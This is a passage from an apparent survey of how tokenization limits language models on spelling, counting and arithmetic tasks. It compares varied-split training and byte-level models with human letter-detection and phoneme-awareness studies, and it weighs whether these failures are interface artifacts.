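Kaushal and Mahowald had already seen a small benefit from varying how words are split when they trained simple embeddings. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, applied a similar idea to training language models. Their program tokenizes a text as usual and then repeats these steps:

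1. Pick one of the tokens at random.
2. Find every way to divide it into two pieces that are both in the vocabulary.
3. Replace the token with one of those pairs, chosen at random. If there are none, leave it alone.

The number of attempts is a fixed fraction of the number of tokens, usually a tenth. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore usually gets 100 attempts and grows by at most 10%.

Suppose the vocabulary contains h, u, g, hu, ug and hug, and the program happens to pick from the same word three times:

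| Token picked | Possible pairs | Pair chosen | Word becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| hug | h + ug, hu + g | h + ug | h, ug |
| ug | u + g | u + g | h, u, g |
| g | none | none | h, u, g |

Over many passages, the model receives "hug" both as a whole token and in pieces, in similar sentences. This gives it evidence about which letters the whole token contains. Every piece is already in the vocabulary, so developers can also use the method on a trained model.

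Sims and colleagues trained a small model of 50 million parameters with StochasTok, and others with ordinary tokenization and with BPE-dropout, an older method that skips some merges at random. They then fine-tuned each on multiple-choice word games, such as picking which of four words has the most n's, contains "ec" or is the longest. The StochasTok model quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy. The BPE-dropout model did considerably worse, and the ordinary one never reached high accuracy. On standard language tests, the StochasTok model did as well as the ordinary one. A model with 275 million parameters showed a similar benefit.

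All of these models received ordinary tokens during fine-tuning and testing. The StochasTok model therefore answered questions about letters that its input didn't show, using what it had learned about spelling in earlier training.

The method also worked after pretraining. Sims and colleagues took the ordinary 50-million-parameter model, already trained for 30,000 steps, and trained it for about 2,000 more with varied splits. After fine-tuning, it too was nearly perfect at the word games. The same amount of extra training with ordinary splits didn't produce this improvement. GPT-2 also improved substantially after 7,000 extra steps with varied splits, but it didn't improve after 7,000 with ordinary ones.

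Addition showed a similar pattern. Sims and colleagues trained models to add numbers up to 1,000 and write the answer backwards. A model trained on numbers split into single digits learned the task but failed when the question used any other tokenization. The StochasTok model became nearly perfect with all four tokenizations they tested, including three not used in its training.

These models are very small, and Sims and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same kinds of question they were tested on. Larger models already know most spellings, so they may gain less from varied splits. They often still have trouble using a spelling, and the word games don't show how much varied splits would help with that.

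A larger model gained little tolerance for unusual splits from a short round of such training. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions, each repeated 30 times, and tested it on science questions in all their languages:

| | Ordinary split | Random split | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 identical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
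| 30 copies, split in varied ways | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Ghosh and Jyothi credit much of the improvement to the variety of splits, but most of it also appeared when every copy was identical. Varied splits kept the relative loss from growing but did not reduce it below its original level. The set of questions may be too small to change how a model of this size processes text.

Some commercial developers have tried a limited version of this training. Zheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks while training DeepSeek-V3, but published no comparison with a model trained without this step.

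### How byte-level models form chunks

Byte-level models give each English letter its own place in the input, but running a large network on every byte would be slow. Many recent designs therefore have three parts. A small network reads the bytes and groups them into chunks, a large network processes one position per chunk, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. The chunks need not come from a fixed list, so a model needs some way to determine where each one ends.

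Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, start a new chunk where the text becomes hard to predict. A small separate model estimates the probability *p*(*v*) that each of the 256 possible bytes comes next, and the program calculates the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*)

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) groups bytes into chunks using *H*, the entropy in bits of a prediction of the next byte. *H* is 0 if one byte is certain, 1 if two are equally likely and 4 if sixteen are. A new chunk begins wherever *H* exceeds a set threshold. In "strawberry", the letters after "strawb" are easy to predict and would probably stay together, while the first letter of the next word is harder to predict and would probably start a new chunk. BLT runs its large network once per chunk, so it uses that network more often where the text is less predictable.

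H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns where to put boundaries as part of its ordinary training, without a separate model for the task.

In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, an open token-based model with about 7 billion parameters, into Bolmo, which reads bytes. They first froze Olmo 3's large network and trained the new parts to reproduce the original model's behavior. Then they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, less than 1% of what pretraining usually takes.

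To decide whether a chunk ends after a byte, Bolmo compares that byte's internal representation with the next byte's. If *a* and *b* are the two representations after a learned transformation, the score is

½ ( 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖) )

The score is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions, and a high score ends the chunk. H-Net uses an equivalent formula but compares each byte with the one before it. Looking ahead to the next byte helps with words like "flowerbed", where a model can't tell that "flower" should be a separate chunk until it reaches the b.

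Bolmo is trained to put boundaries where Olmo's tokenizer would, and it soon matches the tokenizer on more than 99% of bytes, so its chunks are almost the same as Olmo's tokens. Olmo looks up each token's embedding in a table, while Bolmo computes each chunk's representation from the bytes. Bolmo also uses Olmo's table, adding to each byte the embedding of the longest token that ends there. Minixhofer and colleagues say that a larger byte-reading network could generally replace the table, though somewhat less efficiently.

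### Byte-level models on letter tasks

Minixhofer and colleagues tested several models on CUTE and on EXECUTE, a similar benchmark in other languages:

| Model | Input | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolmo 7B | bytes | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, further trained on Bolmo's data | tokens | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | tokens | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | bytes | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| BLT 7B | bytes | 52.3 | 46.3 |
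| EvaByte 6.5B | bytes | 50.8 | 43.8 |

Bolmo scores an average of 19.1 points higher than the original Olmo 3 on the two benchmarks. But its extra training included about 75 million tokens of exercises in spelling, reversing words, and swapping, deleting and replacing letters. Olmo 3, which still reads tokens, gained 15.0 points when trained on the same data, so the remaining 4.1 points may come from reading bytes. None of the words in the exercises appeared in CUTE, though the exercises were much like its questions.

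The practice mattered for the byte-level models too. Minixhofer and colleagues observed that, without it, these models didn't learn about the letters in words during this short training. The researchers think longer or more varied training might also work.

The three byte-level models that other groups trained from scratch all scored below the ordinary Olmo 3. Smaller models gave mixed results on CUTE. Two versions of H-Net scored 17.4 and 24.2, and the token-based OLMo 2 1B scored 27.5. A smaller BLT scored 37.6, but it has about three times as many parameters as OLMo 2 1B when its embeddings are included. Bolmo 1B, which had the practice data, scored 60.0.

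These models differ in their training data as well as their input. Olmo 3 probably trained on much more text than the older byte-level models, so the scores don't show that bytes make letter tasks harder. But the scores do support a remark by Hou and colleagues that even models without tokens struggle with such tasks. They based the remark on earlier work and tested no byte-level models themselves.

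One possible reason is that the large network in these designs still doesn't process letters separately. It receives one representation per chunk, from which the letters may be hard to recover, as Itzhak and Levy found with CharacterBERT. A byte-level model must also learn how to manipulate the letters it receives, such as swapping the t and the r in "there", and predicting ordinary text rarely requires this.

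CUTE doesn't test letter counting, so none of these scores measures how well a byte-level model would count letters in "strawberry".

### Cost and adoption

Bolmo is slightly slower than Olmo 3 when their chunks have the same average length. It writes about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3, and takes about 1 second to read 72,000 bytes, compared with 0.8 seconds. It becomes faster than Olmo 3 when its chunks average about 6.6 bytes, but longer chunks gradually lower its accuracy. These speeds are for one request at a time, and serving many users at once efficiently will take further work.

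Bolmo also scores lower on math, at 48.9 compared with 55.3 for Olmo 3. Most of this difference comes from the extra training, since Olmo 3 fell to 49.8 after training on the same data.

Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes, and report that BLT matches token-based models at that scale. Such comparisons often use bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure depends on the tokenizer:

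bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

An untrained model that assigns equal probability to all 256 bytes needs 8 bits per byte. One that assigns equal probability to 100,000 tokens needs log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits per token. If its tokens average four bytes, that is only about 4.2 bits per byte, although neither model has learned anything.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined 85 trained models that used different tokenizers on the same documents. Bits per byte correlated only weakly with the models' scores on four benchmarks (between −0.30 and 0.02). A byte-level model can therefore match a token-based one in bits per byte and still be better or worse at particular tasks.

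In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still used tokens. They think this is partly because developers keep improving the training of token-based models, so a byte-level model built from scratch would need a very large investment to keep up. Models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8-27B, still use tokenizers, though only some companies publish theirs.

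Several byte-level projects, including *SOMBRERO* (2026) and *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), worked on where to put chunk boundaries. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) aims to make the amount of computation less dependent on chunk size, and *KazByte* (2026) adapts Qwen models to Kazakh through a byte-level add-on. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes a model that keeps every byte separate throughout the network. If chunking makes letters hard to recover, a design like this should do better on letter tasks.

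### Which change fixes which failure

Splitting text differently helps most with long sums, where regrouping the digits nearly doubled Llama's accuracy without any training. A program can also fix most glitch tokens by replacing them with other tokens that spell the same string. In both cases, the model already had the ability it needed, but the usual tokens interfered with it.

Separating letters in the input helps much less with counting. Putting slashes between letters doesn't reliably improve models' judgments about rhyme. For letter games, small models needed further training on text split in varied ways. In poetry, models trained on bytes rhymed better than GPT-2, though differences in their earlier training may explain part of the gap.

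Some errors remain even when the input shows each digit or letter. Models with single-digit tokens still make carrying mistakes, and Rabe and colleagues' model could not reverse words even when given information about each token's letters.

A failure that only retraining fixes could have two causes. The old encoding may have kept the model from learning something, or the model may just have needed more practice, which it could have had with the old encoding too. To tell these apart, researchers can repeat the extra training with the old encoding. For Bolmo, this produced most of the improvement, so Olmo 3 had mainly lacked practice. For StochasTok, it produced little or none, so the models had learned something from the varied splits that they had not learned from ordinary text. But those models then solved the word games with ordinary tokens, so hidden letters had made the games hard to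 learn but not impossible to solve.

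## Human readers and listeners who miss letters and sounds

People miscount letters too, even when the letters are in front of them. In one well-known test, people count the f's in a sentence that starts "Finished files are the result of years of scientific study" and ends "combined with the experience of many years". There are six, but most people find only four or five, according to *The effect of prose context on visual search for letters* (Schindler, 1978). They are especially likely to miss the f in "of", which occurs three times.

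The psychologist Alice Healy studied this kind of mistake in *Detection Errors on the Word The* (1976). People searched a 100-word passage for every t. Schindler reports that 28% of the t's were in the word "the", but these made up 62% of the ones people missed. People were therefore about four times as likely to miss a t in "the" as a t elsewhere. Psychologists call this the missing-letter effect.

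Healy's explanation is that people read in units larger than letters. They process a word and its letters at the same time, and once they recognize the word, they move on without finishing the letters. This happens sooner with more familiar words. *The Missing-Letter Effect in Hebrew* (Koriat, Greenberg and Goldshmid, 1991) summarizes the evidence for this explanation. People missed far fewer letters in "the" when it was misspelled, and fewer when it mixed capital and lowercase letters in an unusual way. They also noticed misspellings of "the" more often than misspellings of other words, so they weren't ignoring it.

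Sound may also play a part, since the f in "of" is pronounced like a v. Schneider and Healy found in *Detecting Phonemes and Letters in Text* that such mismatches between letter and sound lead to errors. But sound can't be the whole explanation, because people who were born deaf also miss the e in "the" more than other e's.

### Searching letter by letter

Schindler gave 200 students ten passages of 60 words, each with a different letter to circle. Half of the passages had their words in scrambled order. The students had a minute for each passage, more than most of them needed, and could check their work. The table gives the share of letters they missed, counting only the first occurrence in each word. Function words are mostly grammatical, such as "of", "the" and "was", and content words are the rest.

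| Letters missed | Ordinary text | Scrambled text |
|---|---|---|
| In function words | 13.65% | 11.07% |
| In content words | 2.83% | 3.41% |

Half of the students were told to search letter by letter and ignore the meaning. They made about as many mistakes as the other half and did about as well on a surprise test of which words had appeared. They may have disregarded the instructions, but Schindler suggests that after years of practice, people can't entirely stop themselves from reading.

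Forty of the words contained the target letter more than once. In ordinary text, the students missed the first occurrence in these words 2.71% of the time and the second 10.54%. They may have stopped searching a word after finding one target, or lost their place while circling it. Of these results, this one most resembles a language model finding only two of the three r's in "strawberry".

### Common words or grammatical words

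"The" is extremely common and is also a function word, so either property could explain why people miss its letters. Koriat and colleagues separated the two properties in Hebrew, where "to" can be a short word (EL) or a single letter attached to the next word, so "to Dan" can be written EL DN or LDN. EL is a very common word, but LDN is not. If people miss letters only in very familiar words, the L in LDN should be no harder to find than the first letter of an ordinary content word.

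Sixty students read sentences at their normal speed and circled a given letter wherever it appeared. They missed 10.7% of its occurrences in content words and 17.5% in separate function words. When the letter was itself an attached function word, like the L in LDN, they missed 22.6%.

The researchers had to judge for themselves how common the words were, because Hebrew word counts didn't list these combinations. They also tested strings that can be read either as one content word or as a prefix and a stem. Readers missed the letter more often when they took it for a prefix. *The extraction of phrase structure during reading* (Koriat and Greenberg, 1994) argues that letters are hardest to notice in the small words and prefixes that show how a phrase is built.

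Later experiments found that a word's function and its frequency both affect how often readers miss its letters. *Aural and Written Language Elicit the Same Processes* (Laplante, Geraghty and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the French word *or*, which can mean "whereas" or "gold". Readers missed the r more often when the word meant "whereas", even though the two meanings are about equally common. In English, readers missed more t's in "time" and "cost" than in "tine" and "cyst", which are rarer but also content words.

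Eye movements don't explain the effect either. Readers skip "the" more often than other words, but they miss its letters even when they look straight at it. The effect also appears when words flash one at a time in the same place. Klein and Saint-Aubin (2016) review five decades of research in *What a Simple Letter-Detection Task Can Tell Us About Cognitive Processes* and propose that readers withdraw their attention sooner from some words than from others, which leaves less time to notice a letter.

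They apply the same explanation to listening. Laplante and colleagues had 36 people read a French story and circle every p, while another 36 listened to it and pressed a key whenever they heard the sound. Both groups missed the p more often in the function word *puis* (then) than in the equally common *près* (close). People tend to slur function words, which could explain the listeners' errors, so the researchers repeated the test with a synthetic voice that pronounced each word separately. Listeners still missed the sound more often in function words.

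### Letters are easier to see in words

A familiar word can also make its letters easier to see. In the experiments in Wheeler's *Processes in Word Recognition* (1970), people briefly saw either a four-letter word or a single letter, and then chose which of two letters had been there. After "work", for example, they might choose between k and d. Both make a word, so knowing English doesn't help with guessing. People did about 10% better with whole words than with single letters, a result known as the word superiority effect. Wheeler tested five explanations for it and rejected them all.

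This result is compatible with the missing-letter effect. Wheeler's participants saw only one word, whereas someone reading a passage is already moving on to the next word.

Larson (2005), in *The science of word recognition*, reviews two decades of evidence that people recognize a word by its letters rather than by its outline, as some typographers believe. When people glimpse a string of colored letters, they sometimes see one letter in the color of another. Prinzmetal, Treiman and Rho, in *How to see a reading unit*, used these mistakes to show that syllables can also act as units in vision. Readers therefore use letters, syllables and whole words together, while a language model's input divides the text in only one way.

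### Sounds that people cannot separate

Anyone who looks for the letters in "of" can see them. People who can hear a word but can't separate it into sounds are a closer parallel to language models, whose tokens hide the letters inside them.

*Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?* (Morais, Cary and colleagues, 1979) tested 60 adults in a poor farming area of Portugal. Thirty had never learned to read, and the other thirty had learned at 15 or older. Some had to remove the first sound of a word, turning "purso" into *urso* (bear), and others had to add one. They had 15 practice trials with corrections, then 20 test trials.

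In half of the test trials, both the question and the answer were made-up words. These trials are the best test, because with real words people can search their memory for a word that sounds similar. The adults who couldn't read got 19% of these trials right, and half of those adults got none right. Adults who had learned to read late got 72% right.

The difficulty was specific to single sounds. In a related experiment, 12 adults who couldn't read reversed the order of syllables correctly 48% of the time, but the order of sounds only 9%.

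One objection is that some people may never have learned to read because they had trouble separating sounds in the first place. Read, Zhang and colleagues (1986), in *The ability to manipulate speech sounds depends on knowing alphabetic writing*, addressed this by testing people in Beijing who could all read. Each Chinese character stands for a whole syllable. Since 1958, schools had also taught pinyin, which spells Chinese in Roman letters, for about four weeks before introducing characters. Whether someone knew pinyin therefore depended mostly on when they had gone to school. The results were very similar to those from Portugal:

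| Correct answers | Real words | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal: never learned to read | 36% | 19% |
| Portugal: learned to read late | 89% | 72% |
| Beijing: characters only | 37% | 21% |
| Beijing: characters and pinyin | 93% | 83% |

The Beijing groups were small, with 18 people who knew only characters and 12 who also knew pinyin. The first group was also older, averaging 49 years to the second group's 33, and had three years less schooling. But individual cases support the researchers' explanation. The best score in the characters-only group came from a tailor who had learned a little pinyin from her son. Several people in the other group could barely read pinyin any more but still did well.

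People can acquire the skill without learning an alphabet. Thirteen people in the characters-only group tried the task again with a different sound. Most didn't improve, but one went from one correct answer out of ten to all ten.

Morais and colleagues point out that their results concern deliberate analysis. People who can't remove a sound from a word may still unconsciously use individual sounds to understand speech. *The graphical basis of phones and phonemes* (2007) questions whether speech consists of separate sounds, noting that the people who find this idea obvious all learned an alphabet as children.

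### Tokens compared with hearing

Someone who hears the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" doesn't see the word's letters, so they have to remember the spelling and count in their head. A model that receives "strawberry" as token 101830 is in this respect more like a listener than a reader. The listener and the model both face a perceptual limit, meaning that what they receive lacks a distinction present in the written text. A reader who overlooks the f in "of" has a different problem, because the f is on the page.

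The comparison with hearing is imperfect. A listener can make a reasonable attempt at spelling an unfamiliar name because its sound gives clues to the spelling, whereas a token's number gives none. On the other hand, "their" and "there" have different tokens, as do "The" and "the", even though each pair sounds the same.

A reader who is told that there are six f's can go back and find them, and a listener can ask the speaker to spell a word. A model can attend to an earlier token again, but it gets the same token, not the letters. It can write the letters out, but it relies on spelling learned in training, and if it gets the spelling wrong, it will count the wrong letters. Running a program is closer to looking again, because the program receives the word's actual letters if the model copies the word correctly.

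People also learn their units through experience and can switch between them, while a model's vocabulary is fixed before training starts. But this flexibility has limits. The students in Schindler's study did no better when told to search letter by letter, and most of the adults who knew only characters couldn't isolate a sound even after practice.

Misspelling a word can make its letters more accessible to both people and models. An unfamiliar spelling of "the" probably holds a reader's attention for longer. A model's tokenizer splits a typo such as "dicionary" into smaller pieces than the correct spelling.

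People miss the most letters in very common words, which they give little attention, whereas models have the most trouble with tokens that were rare in training, because they have learned little about them.

None of the participants in these experiments had to count the letters in words they heard, so their error rates can't be compared with those of models. For a fair comparison, people would have to hear the words and answer immediately, without writing anything down.

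### Failures with no known human counterpart

Some of the stranger behavior of models has a human parallel. When ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website", it replaced an unfamiliar string with a familiar one. The participants in Portugal and Beijing often did the same, giving a real word when the correct answer was a made-up one. Asked to add a sound to "abati", two of the Portuguese adults answered *batata* (potato). Readers also correct text without noticing. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* cites experiments in which people often missed that a short word such as "of" was omitted or repeated.

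Other model failures have no counterpart in these studies, although the researchers weren't looking for one. The clearest is the inability to repeat a string like "SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT read as "distribute". People can usually repeat a made-up word even if they can't analyze it. Some of the Portuguese adults who couldn't remove the m from "mosa" said "mosa" again. The nearest human case may be deep dyslexia, a disorder caused by brain damage in which people sometimes read a word aloud as another with a related meaning. That resembles DeepSeek's reading of "Kasarangang" as "temperature", but not ChatGPT's unrelated answer, "distribute".

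Haslett's results with Chinese characters also seem to be specific to models, because a person reading the characters never sees the bytes that led GPT-4o to link "camel" with "tailbone". A person adding on paper also doesn't face the token boundaries behind GPT-3.5's mistakes in long sums, since an extra digit in the answer goes in a new column.

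## Interface artifact or unhuman perception: the arguments

Language models have failed at several tasks that look easy. They miscounted the r's in "strawberry", older ones were bad at math, Claude overlooked trees the player can cut down in a Pokémon game, and models scored poorly on visual puzzles. *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* (Long, 2025) argues that all of these failures happen because the model can't see what people are asking about.

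Long posted this on LessWrong, an online forum, and readers disagreed about what follows from it. If a model can't see letters, its mistakes may reveal no more about its intelligence than a person's mistakes reading a blurred sign. Or the mistakes may come from a deeper difference that remains even when the model answers correctly.

### What each side has to show

A failure is an interface artifact if it comes from how the input is encoded and goes away when only the encoding changes. People who call a failure an artifact usually also want to conclude that it is no evidence about how well the model thinks, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

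Those who argue for unhuman perception also have to show more than the undisputed fact that models receive tokens and people don't. They have to show that this difference lasts beyond the input, so that a model's grasp of text stays unlike a person's however much it learns.

Whether a model's input differs from ours is a separate question from whether its thinking does. Someone who reads braille takes in text through the fingertips and can understand a novel as well as anyone else. A pocket calculator receives a number one digit at a time, as a person might read it out, but adds in a different way than people do.

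In this debate, a model "sees" a letter if its input displays the letter, so neither question depends on whether the model literally perceives anything. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, also puts "sees" in quotation marks when explaining tokenization. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) repeats the common observation that language models can't sense because they have no sensory processing, but adds that a system without senses might still have a form of cognitive consciousness.

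### The case for an artifact

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The failures depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.
2. They shrink or disappear when the split changes.
3. The abilities that the task is supposed to test are otherwise intact.
4. The failures therefore say little about the model's cognition.

The interface-artifact argument relies on a distinction that psychologists make between competence and performance. A student who knows the subject can fail an exam because of nerves. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies this distinction to language models. It defines competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, and performance as how close the system's behavior comes to that standard. Researchers often point out that a model can do well on a test without having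 the underlying ability, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that they seldom consider the reverse, that a model may have the ability and fail for some other reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization among the things that can affect performance in this way, along with prompt format, context length and limits on the output.

One of Millière and Rathkopf's examples is a letter-string analogy in which ABC changes to ABE and the model has to change MNO in the same way (to MNQ). Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a program. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop. People also have to keep track of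 positions, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet while they do it.

The premises hold better for some failures than for others. Mistakes in long sums and on glitch tokens follow the tokenizer closely, and splitting the same text differently makes both much rarer. The premises hold less well for letter counting, where errors barely correlated with the number of tokens in a word and separating the letters helped little or not at all.

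Some failures also shrink without a change in encoding. For example, extra training removed nearly all of GPT-4o's errors in counting r's, so insufficient training must have been part of the cause.

Success on the "strawberry" question is now poor evidence for either side. Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that the leading models answered it correctly but failed on slight variations. Gemini, for example, answered incorrectly when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a confusing remark in parentheses. They also published screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on this question. They selected their examples from a few attempts, so the examples don't show how often the models failed.

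Long's post gives some support to the premise that other abilities are intact. Long tested Claude on a puzzle from ARC, a set of problems about patterns in colored grids. Claude failed completely from screenshots, but solved the puzzle when Long typed out the grid so that each square was one token. Claude could evidently work out the pattern once its input showed the grid clearly, though this was only one puzzle.

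Counting seems less intact. Some small models miscounted ten apples even though each "apple" was a single token. Conde and colleagues also point out that a person who has learned to count one letter can count any other. Training GPT-4o on r's, however, improved its counting of m's but barely changed its counting of a's.

Tokenization hides letters from the model, and whether that excuses a wrong answer depends on what the test is for. If you want to know whether a model can count, having to recall the spelling interferes with the test, but if you want to know what access it has to letters, recalling the spelling is the ability you are testing. People who argue about counting the r's in "strawberry" often don't say which ability they mean to test.

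To decide what counts as a distraction, Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts. Tokenization is hard to classify by this criterion because the embedding for "strawberry" that hides the three r's is the same one the model uses when it writes a good recipe for strawberry jam.

Another of their explanations fits letter counting better. They argue that a model may fail because it can do too little computation before it answers. This plausibly explains why models that miscount when they answer immediately often succeed after writing the letters out. If so, the mistake is weak evidence of what the model can do with more time, but its cause is partly the limit of a single forward pass, which would remain if the encoding changed.

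A model's failure to use knowledge it has may reveal something about its cognition. A commenter on Long's post noted that older models could write out the letters and count them if a user told them to, but wouldn't do this unprompted because they didn't predict that the question would be hard. A person who can't read small print, by contrast, knows to get their glasses. Not knowing when to take more care is a weakness of judgment that the tokenizer doesn't cause. Reasoning models have less of this weakness, since they often split words into letters in their working without being told.

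Critics can also expect too much of language models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. People who miss the f in "of" can still read, and psychologists treat the mistake as a slip, so a fair comparison would allow models some slips too.

### The case for a difference in kind

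The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Developers fix the tokens before the model learns anything.
2. Everything the model learns about language, it learns from tokens.
3. Tokens affect its judgments on questions that have nothing to do with spelling.
4. The model can't look inside a token.

It concludes that a model's access to text differs in kind from a person's.

Zimmerman and colleagues call tokens the "eye" of a language model because tokens determine which patterns in a text the model can learn from directly. Shoemaker, writing from the humanities, also stresses that models learn from tokens, not words, and would call this material "textuality" instead of language.

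In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgment into seven stages and match each with a stage in a language model. They pair tokenization with the stage at which people recognize objects, intentions and threats. They conclude that "one system parses a world; the other segments a string", and that the resulting errors are structural, not superficial.

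This comparison is mismatched because tokenization is only the first step in a language model, and later layers do most of the interpretation. The light-sensitive cells in a person's eye don't recognize intentions either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' main example is also weak. They say a tokenizer may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist", but they don't name a tokenizer that does so or a model that misread the word because of it. Even a model that received those two tokens could learn from context what they mean together.

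Developers fix the tokens in advance, but many tokens resemble units of human language. Zimmerman and colleagues stripped everything but Latin letters from GPT-4o's vocabulary, which left 72,151 distinct entries. About 39% of these matched a list of English words, prefixes and suffixes. They suggest that human language and compression methods such as byte-pair encoding arrive at similar units because both favor efficiency. But more than 80% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in one of their word lists had no token of their own, although that list includes many very rare words.

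One study examined what learning from tokens does to a model by following the token "run" through the layers of RoBERTa and grouping its occurrences by similarity. Some groups came from "rung" and "runnels", which the tokenizer had split so that they began with "run". The model therefore started from the same embedding for words with unrelated meanings. But these occurrences formed their own groups, so the later layers had apparently distinguished the words.

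They also asked ChatGPT about "besperple", an archaic word meaning roughly "bespatter". ChatGPT explained it as the prefix "bes" plus "perple", apparently the same pieces the tokenizer had produced, but the real prefix is "be". Tokenization may have caused the error, but this is only one conversation, and a person who had never seen the word might also divide it wrongly.

Other evidence suggests that models can largely overcome an awkward split. Haslett cites several studies in which the early layers combine a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word that depends little on how the tokenizer split the word. Zimmerman and colleagues concede in a postscript that models may build abstractions on top of tokens and so may not be very constrained by them in practice. They also say that they do not intend their measurements to prove their broader claims.

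Arithmetic provides better evidence that tokens affect how a model thinks. When GPT-4o and Gemma 3 misaligned the digits of long numbers, they most often shifted a number by the length of one full token.

But an unfamiliar method is not always a worse one. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They think we should judge a method by how general and flexible it is. Claude 3.5 Haiku measures a line by rotating one curve against another instead of counting characters, and it usually puts the line breaks in the right places. The misaligned sums are a problem because the method fails on longer numbers, not because it is strange.

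The best support for the claim that tokens affect unrelated judgments comes from Chinese, where models rated two characters as closer in meaning if they shared a first token. The effect was moderate, but few users would suspect anything was wrong with the answer. People show a similar tendency in experiments Haslett cites, where the radicals in Chinese characters influence how people process them, even though a radical is sometimes a poor guide to the meaning. People and models both rely on parts that usually help, but a reader can see the radical, whereas the model's cue comes from how computers store the character.

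### A tool for looking closer

Unlike a human reader, a model can't look at a word again and notice its letters. Some commenters on Long's post thought a simple tool could make up for this.

OpenAI's o3 could zoom in on part of a picture, and one commenter suggested giving models a similar tool for words. A model that needed to count the e's in "strawberry" would call the tool, which would return the word as ten separate letters. The vocabulary already contains single letters as tokens, and models can use them. Another commenter proposed a less cumbersome version, in which the model would write a special token in the middle of a sentence and the software running the model would insert the letters directly into the text.

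A critic agreed that the tool could work for "strawberry" but said it was not a general solution, because many properties have no single part to zoom in on. The shape of an object, for example, is spread over the whole image. There may be no single pixel that shows that a tree in Pokémon can be cut down, and if there is one, the model still has to know which pixel to check. A model could consult a rhyming dictionary to find out whether two words rhyme well enough for a poem, but people have not compiled a dictionary for every property that might matter.

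The commenter who had defended the tool replied that rhyme was a different problem. "Read" can be pronounced so that it doesn't rhyme with "bead", and the letters don't show which pronunciation is meant. The critic answered that even English spelling is a fairly good guide to sound. Both points are correct. The tool would give the model the letters, but the model would still need to have learned how letters relate to sounds. This may be why putting slashes between letters didn't reliably help models judge rhymes.

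They also disagreed about whether using a tool is anything like looking. The defender said that people mostly perceive things already grouped into larger units and have to pay close attention to notice letters. The missing-letter effect supports this. The critic objected that people don't learn to recognize things by running a program every time they see something new. A person may also notice that a word looks odd before deciding to examine it, whereas a model would need some other reason to use the tool.

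The proposal also wouldn't work for words the model can't copy, if the model has to type the word into the tool. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT wrote "distribute", so it would probably have sent the tool the wrong word. A tool that took the string directly from the user's message would avoid this, as long as the model could specify where the word was.

The premise that a model can't look inside a token is true of a model alone, but less true of a model with tools. A model with tools can use one to get the letters in a word, but it still first receives every word as tokens.

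### The comparison with restored sight

If letters on request aren't enough, developers could give a trained model all of its text as single letters or bytes. The critic of the zoom tool argued that this still wouldn't be the same as training the model on bytes, because the model wouldn't have learned how to use that input. In the critic's analogy, surgery doesn't immediately give normal eyesight to someone born blind, because they lack years of experience with seeing.

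The comparison fits several results. Giving Llama 3.1 8B separate letters improved its counting only a little and lowered its score on a wider set of spelling questions. Byte-level models also needed training on such questions before they answered them well.

Models that take in images and sound show a similar pattern. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models given both pictures and text tend to neglect the pictures when answering questions, and audio models answer from the transcript instead of the voice. A model may have access to information and still rely on whatever its training made most useful.

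But a trained language model is less like a person born blind than the comparison suggests. Its training data contains many single letters, in abbreviations, typos and spelled-out words. Qwen2.5 7B performed well on text split into separate characters without further training, and a short round of training on text split in varied ways was enough to prepare a small model for letter games. A better comparison might be someone who knows the alphabet well but has always read whole words, and now has to read one letter at a time.

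### Would a byte-level model read as people do?

Suppose developers trained a model on bytes from the beginning and kept every byte separate throughout the network. If tokenization is all that makes a model's access to text unhuman, this model should read as people do.

With English spelling it would come close. The word "strawberry" would reach it as ten numbers:

115, 116, 114, 97, 119, 98, 101, 114, 114, 121

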